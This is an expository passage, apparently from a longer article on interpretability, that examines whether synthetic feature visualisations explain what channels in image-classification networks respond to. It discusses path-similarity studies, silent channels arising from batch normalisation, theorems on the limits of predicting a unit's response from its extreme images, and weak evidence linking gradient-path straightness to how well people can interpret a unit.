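The study used a small sample because comparing every pair of validation photographs from different classes would have taken about 1,800 years. It covered ten randomly chosen classes, with ten synthetic images for each, and compared only a fraction of the pairs. The curve is smoothed over seven layers, and the band around it shows the standard deviation, not statistical significance.

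A value of 0 means that the synthetic image and the photographs have about as much in common as a photograph of a cat and a photograph of a lorry. Those two photographs may well excite many of the same early neurons, so a value of 0 doesn't mean that the synthetic image and the photographs excite separate sets of neurons.

Layout may also lower the score, because the comparison treats each position in a channel separately. The largest layer, for example, has 64 channels of 112 × 112 positions, or 802,816 activations in total. Fur in the middle of one image therefore doesn't match fur in the corner of another. ImageNet photographs tend to have their subject in the middle, while synthetic class images often repeat a pattern across the frame. Averaging each channel over its grid before ranking would show how much of the difference comes from layout.

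In early layers, the two baselines may be close because most classes share the edges and colours that these layers detect. With baselines of 0.31 and 0.30, a change of 0.005 in the synthetic image's correlation would move the normalised value by half the scale. Geirhos and colleagues left out the few layers where the baselines differed by less than 0.01, but in layers just above that cut-off, the normalised values are still sensitive to small changes in correlation.

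Another possible explanation is that the network processes any unusual input differently. Geirhos and colleagues checked this by recalculating the baselines with photographs from two other datasets. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as ImageNet, but standard networks' accuracy is roughly 10–15% lower on it. NINCO contains only classes that ImageNet lacks. In both datasets, photographs of the same class were still much more similar to each other than synthetic images were to ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. An ordinary change of dataset therefore doesn't explain the result, though they accept that synthetic images may be much further from ImageNet than NINCO is.

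This check compares unusual photographs with one another, not with ImageNet's photographs. A closer test would compare photographs of a class with paintings or line drawings of the same class. If the paintings or drawings also scored near 0, low similarity to photographs would not be specific to optimised images.

The measurement also leaves out the channels that most feature visualisations are made for. A class image depends on every layer, whereas the image for a centre neuron in mixed4a depends only on the layers before it. So low similarity in mixed4a for a class image doesn't imply that a mixed4a channel's own synthetic image activates the channel by an unusual route through the earlier layers.

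The method could be adapted to a centre neuron. The neuron's top nine photographs would replace the photographs of the class, and random photographs would supply the lower baseline. The calculation should include only earlier neurons that can affect the centre neuron. Nine photographs make only 36 pairs, so the calculation for one channel would probably take minutes.

Even a high score would not prove that the image is a good explanation. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to grass in a network trained on photographs in which all the cows stand on grass. A realistic synthetic image of cows on grass would pass the test, although the cows are irrelevant to the unit. Top-activating photographs pass almost by definition, and they too can show things that are irrelevant to the unit.

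Geirhos and colleagues suggest that photographs may have helped people more than synthetic images did because the two take different paths through the network. This is possible, but the trials mostly tested channels in intermediate layers, while path similarity was measured for outputs. Comparing path similarity with people's scores for the same channels would test the idea directly.

### Later measurements

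As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a repetition of the path-similarity measurement, but some later work bears on the same question. Gorgun compared synthetic images of five dog breeds with photographs in the penultimate layer of ResNet50, just before the class scores. In a two-dimensional t-SNE plot, which places similar images close together, the photographs formed five separate clusters. Images made with a Fourier method based on the 2017 recipe all fell on a single point, away from every photograph.

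This looks worse than the InceptionV1 result, where similarity had begun to rise by the late layers. But t-SNE is unreliable for judging how far apart distant groups are, and Gorgun used a different network and different optimisation settings. The same plot included images from DeepInversion, a method that steers images towards statistics the network stored during training. These images fell within the correct clusters, but Gorgun found it hard to recognise a dog in them. A network can therefore represent an image much as it represents photographs, even when people struggle to recognise what the image shows.

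The networks' classifications also show a mismatch. The five networks Gorgun tested ranked the intended class first for between 16% and 60% of the Fourier images. In one example, ResNet50 gave an image optimised by MACO for "Maltese dog" a probability of 41% for silky terrier and 20% for coral reef. While raising one class score, the optimiser can raise others even more. Poor settings for the older methods may again account for part of the mismatch.

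*Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* (2026) describes a more extreme case in image encoders, which are networks that turn images into lists of numbers for comparison. Its optimised images are white canvases with sparse edits, yet they score as highly similar to photographs of a chosen subject. The similarity score generally rose as the researchers gradually changed the white canvas into the optimised image, but it often fell sharply before recovering as they blended the optimised image into a real photograph. They conclude that an encoder can produce the same score in two distinct ways.

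That result concerns an encoder's whole output rather than a single channel, but the blending test would also work on a centre neuron. A researcher could mix the neuron's synthetic image with one of its top photographs in small steps and record the activation at each step. The researcher would also need to blend two top photographs as a control, because mixing any two pictures weakens the contrast of both.

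### Silent channels and outgoing connections

Some channels have a synthetic image but no natural photograph that excites them. Geirhos and colleagues counted these silent channels in their 2023 preprint. The totals and shares in the table are approximate and leave out the convolutions in the ResNets' shortcuts.

| Network | Silent channels | Channels in total | Silent share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 8 | 3,904 | 0.2% |
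| ResNet50 | 156 | 22,720 | 0.7% |
| InceptionV1 | 0 | about 7,000 | 0% |

The preprint also reports 100,585 silent neurons in ResNet18. The eight channels are probably in the first layer, where each channel has 112 × 112 = 12,544 neurons, which would explain the high total. Eight silent channels there would contain 100,352 neurons, leaving only 233 silent neurons in the rest of the network. A silent centre neuron in an otherwise active channel would then be very rare.

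Geirhos and colleagues traced many silent channels to batch normalisation, a step after the convolution that multiplies each channel by one learned number and adds another. Suppose a filter's sum is z and batch normalisation turns it into 0.1z − 3. If no photograph raises z above 20, the result for photographs never exceeds −1, so the ReLU sets it to zero. A synthetic image that raises z to 200 gives an activation of 17.

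The channel's synthetic image looks ordinary because its filter is ordinary. When the optimiser works on the pre-ReLU activation, subtracting 3 doesn't affect the gradient. Multiplying by 0.1 shrinks the gradient equally for every pixel, and Adam largely cancels this out. The optimiser therefore produces much the same image as it would for an active channel with the same filter. The preprint shows ten synthetic images, five of them from silent channels, and identifies the silent ones in a footnote.

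Printing the activations beside the top nine photographs would immediately expose a silent channel, because all nine values would be zero. If the researcher ranks photographs by pre-ReLU activation instead, a silent channel's top nine may share a convincing theme, because the order still depends on the filter. Only the negative values would then show that the channel doesn't respond to any of them.

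The pre-sum column in a ResNet18 display is an exception because there is no ReLU before the addition. A channel that is negative for every photograph still lowers the sum and can affect later layers.

Silent channels are rare, but they illustrate the wider problem that a channel's function also depends on where its output goes. Geirhos and colleagues cite a 1988 paper in which Lehky and Sejnowski made this argument about a network that computed shape from shading.

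The synthetic image, the top photographs and their activations depend only on the layers up to the channel, so replacing every later layer would not change them. If two channels had identical incoming weights and responded to fur, later layers could use one as evidence for "dog" and the other as evidence against "car". Their synthetic images and top photographs would still be identical, as would the results of every test of what excites them. This would be true even if one channel's outgoing weights were all zero and it had no effect on later layers. To tell such channels apart, a researcher has to examine the outgoing weights or use ablation.

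### What the most and least exciting images can prove

Even someone who cares only about what excites a channel needs more than its most and least exciting images. To prove this, Geirhos and colleagues treat a unit as a function f that takes an image and outputs a number between 0 and 1. An image is a list of d values, each also between 0 and 1. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, d is 150,528. A perfect visualisation would provide four things:

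Φ(f) = (x_min, x_max, f_min, f_max)

These are the least exciting image, the most exciting image and the activations they produce. Researchers usually have less, since gradient ascent only approximates the most exciting image and many displays leave out the least exciting one.

A person who predicts the response to other images from Φ(f) is using some rule D. The proofs cover every possible rule, so they don't depend on how clever the person is. The proofs measure a rule by its worst error over all images.

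One simple rule is to predict the midpoint between f_min and f_max for every image. Its error can never be more than half the range. The main theorem states that for every rule D and every function f, there is another function f′ of the same type with the same Φ for which

max over x of |f′(x) − D(Φ(f′))(x)| ≥ (f′_max − f′_min) / 2

No rule can therefore guarantee a better result than always predicting the midpoint. This holds for neural networks in general and for several narrower types of function.

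For example, between 0 and 1, the functions x and x¹⁰ both have their minimum of 0 at x = 0 and their maximum of 1 at x = 1, so Φ is the same for both. But at x = 0.8, the first equals 0.8 and the second about 0.11. Someone who knows only the extremes can't tell whether the value at 0.8 is nearer the maximum or the minimum.

The table shows what happens when the observer also knows the function's type. "No" means that no rule can guarantee the prediction.

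| What the observer knows about the function | Value within a small error | Whether the value is nearer the maximum or the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network | No | No |
| It is a network that fits some training data as well as possible | No | No |
| Its slope never exceeds a known limit L | No | Only for small L |
| It consists of affine pieces (constant slope within each), as in a ReLU network | No | No |
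| It is monotonic (it never changes direction) | No | No |
| It is convex (it never rises above a straight line between two of its points) | No | No |
| It is affine, with two or more inputs | No | No |
| It is affine, with one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

Knowing that the network was trained doesn't help unless the observer also knows something about the data, because very different functions can be the best fit to different datasets. Knowing that the function is convex helps a little, since it lowers the proven minimum for the worst error from half the range to a quarter.

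An affine function multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant. Surprisingly, even functions this simple can share both extremes and still differ. The most exciting image sets each pixel to 1 where its weight is positive and to 0 where it is negative, so it shows the sign of every weight but not its size. For example, 0.9x₁ − 0.1x₂ + 0.1 and 0.1x₁ − 0.9x₂ + 0.9 both have a minimum of 0 at (0, 1) and a maximum of 1 at (1, 0), but at (1, 1) the first equals 0.9 and the second 0.1. With only one input, the two extremes determine the single weight exactly.

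Limiting the slope is the most realistic way to make prediction possible. In one dimension, a function that rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 with a slope of at most 1 must be a straight line. If the slope can reach 2, the endpoints no longer determine the function. It could stay at 0 until x = 0.5 and then climb to 1, or climb to 1 by x = 0.5 and stay there. At x = 0.5, these two functions differ by the whole range.

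Adversarial examples show that ordinary image networks can be very steep. Training a network to resist them tends to make it less steep. This may be why synthetic images were more helpful for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 than for an ordinary one in the 2023 trial, although that trial didn't measure steepness.

### What the proofs leave open

The proofs show that correct predictions can't be guaranteed, but they don't show that people will usually be wrong. For almost any function that a rule predicts well, there is another with the same extremes that it predicts badly. The channel under study may still be one that the rule predicts well. Geirhos and colleagues use this point to reconcile the theorems with the trials, in which people did better than chance. They add that the participants' task was easier than the one in the theorems, because the test photographs came from the two ends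 of the ranking.

How often ordinary training produces the functions that defeat a rule is an open problem, and solving it would require a much better theory of what training produces. The counterexamples are argued to be simple enough for a network to learn, so that the proofs don't depend on freak cases. Until the problem is solved, experiments provide the more useful evidence. In the 2023 trial, accuracy with synthetic images fell almost to chance once the test photographs were less extreme, which is the kind of failure the theory allows.

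Nine photographs and their activations give the observer nine more known values. In the one-dimensional example, one more value at x = 0.9 would distinguish the two functions, because x is 0.9 there and x¹⁰ is 0.35. If the observer also knew that the function was monotonic and its value at 0.9 was 0.35, its value at 0.8 would have to lie between 0 and 0.35. A guess halfway between could be wrong by at most 0.17, compared with 0.5 without the extra value.

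This is hard to extend to images. On a number line, a known value at 0.9 restricts the values on either side of it. Photographs vary along 150,528 dimensions, and few new photographs lie between two old ones in any useful sense. Geirhos and colleagues expect their results to hold for top-activating photographs too, because two simple functions can share five or ten peaks and still differ near those peaks.

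The top nine images are also a poor choice of extra points, since they all have high activations and reveal little about the rest of the range. Zhou and colleagues argue that images selected by a high threshold tend to cluster just above it, so a small change in the threshold can replace many of them. Their evidence comes from a toy model with points on a plane, where raising the average activation from 5 to 7 increased the share of selected points within 0.05 of the threshold from 1.0% to 1.9%.

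Testing on random photographs would support a more modest guarantee. Suppose a researcher uses a written description of the channel to predict its activations on 300 randomly chosen photographs, and every prediction is close enough. Then, with 95% confidence, the description fails on less than about 1% of similar photographs. This guarantee doesn't cover unusual images, but it requires no assumptions about the function the channel computes.

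### Path linearity

Geirhos and colleagues still call feature visualisation a useful tool for analysing what a network has learned, and hope that others will develop more reliable versions. A conference summary of *Don’t trust your eyes* recommends using feature visualisation to explore and to generate hypotheses, not to confirm them. It also suggests building more structure into networks, so that researchers know more about the functions they are trying to interpret.

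The theory suggests that simpler functions should be easier to interpret. To test this, Geirhos and colleagues measured how straight the path of gradient ascent was for 84 units of InceptionV1. They started from each of the 20 photographs that activated a unit most, ran 512 steps of optimisation and measured the angle between each gradient and the next. An affine function has the same gradient everywhere, so all the angles would be zero.

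They then compared the average angles with people's scores for the same units in the 2023 trial. Over the first few steps, units with smaller angles tended to have higher scores (a rank correlation of −0.36, p = 0.001). Over all 512 steps, the correlation was only −0.13 and no longer significant (p = 0.23). The path's average distance from a straight line between its start and finish had almost no correlation with the scores (0.02, p = 0.86).

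Geirhos and colleagues call this preliminary evidence, and it is weak. The link appears in only one of two measures, and only near the start of the path. They calculated the correlation for many path lengths, so the p-value for the most favourable length probably overstates the evidence. The angles may also reflect more than the function's shape. If the optimisation included the usual random shifts and rotations, the gradient would change from step to step even for a unit whose response was affine.

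A stronger test would be to train otherwise similar networks with and without a penalty for changes in the gradient, then give people the same prediction task for both. Geirhos and colleagues suggest enforcing linearity through training or architecture, but did not try either.
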